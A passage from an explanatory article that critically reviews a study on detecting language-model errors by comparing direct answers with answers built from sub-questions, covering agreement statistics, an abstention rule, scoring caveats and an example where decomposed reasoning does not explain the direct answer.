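| Dataset | Questions with agreement | Direct answer right when they agree | Direct answer right when they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
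| Mintaka | 94% | about 90% | about 30% |
| MuSiQue | 65% | about 70% | about 25% |

The researchers' own measure makes the signal look stronger. They divide the number of correct direct answers that agree with the step-by-step answer by the number that don't, which gives 42 for GPT-5.1 on Mintaka. But across all questions in that dataset, the two answers agree about 15 times as often as they disagree, so the measure would be about 15 even if agreement were unrelated to correctness.

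Their rule replaces the direct answer with "I don't know" whenever it disagrees with the assistive answer. On GPT-5.1, the rule separated right from wrong answers better than asking the model "Are you sure?" on four of the six datasets, about as well on Mintaka, and worse on CRAG. It also did much better than asking the same question several times. On MuSiQue, repeating the question seven times and looking for a majority caught 5% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, while comparing direct with assistive answers caught 59%. The model often repeats the same mistake when it gets the same prompt, so having it reach the answer a different way is a better check.

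The scores need more careful interpretation for weak models. The rule gets an F1 of 0.91 for finding Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on MuSiQue, but 88% of that model's direct answers are wrong, so rejecting every answer would score 0.94.

Disagreement also doesn't show which answer to use instead. Among the questions where GPT-5.1 got at least one of the two answers wrong, only the assistive answer was right in 15% of cases, only the direct one in 18%, and neither in 67%. Madhwal and colleagues label these cases as disagreements, but they must include questions on which both answers were wrong in the same way, because the percentages for Mintaka can't come from the 19 or so questions on which the answers disagreed. The rule can't detect an error when the model makes the same mistake both ways.

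The rule also depends on sub-questions that someone has checked. Madhwal and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash draft theirs, and note that weaker models often can't write reliable ones. If the model under test wrote its own, a disagreement could also mean it had split the question badly.

### Which answer the steps explain

In factored decomposition, the model's sub-answers are in the prompt when it gives its final answer, whereas its replies to the separate sub-questions in VQA-introspect and Omanic are not. Changing the sub-answers in factored decomposition often changes the final answer, so a reader who sees a wrong sub-answer has good reason to suspect the final answer.

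But the list describes only the answer that the model reached this way, which may differ from the one it gives when asked directly. In one of Madhwal and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. The artist was Larry Elmore, born on 5 August 1948, and the model gave that date when asked directly. When it worked through the sub-questions, it named Keith Parkinson instead and gave his birthday, 22 October 1958.

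The sub-answers explain the 1958 date, since the model named the wrong person and then gave that person's birthday, but they give no evidence of how it got the 1948 date. Madhwal and colleagues suspect a shortcut in such cases, although, as with HotpotQA, the wording of the sub-question may be the cause instead. A developer who wants the sub-answers to explain the answer users see has to give users the step-by-step answer, which was wrong in this case.
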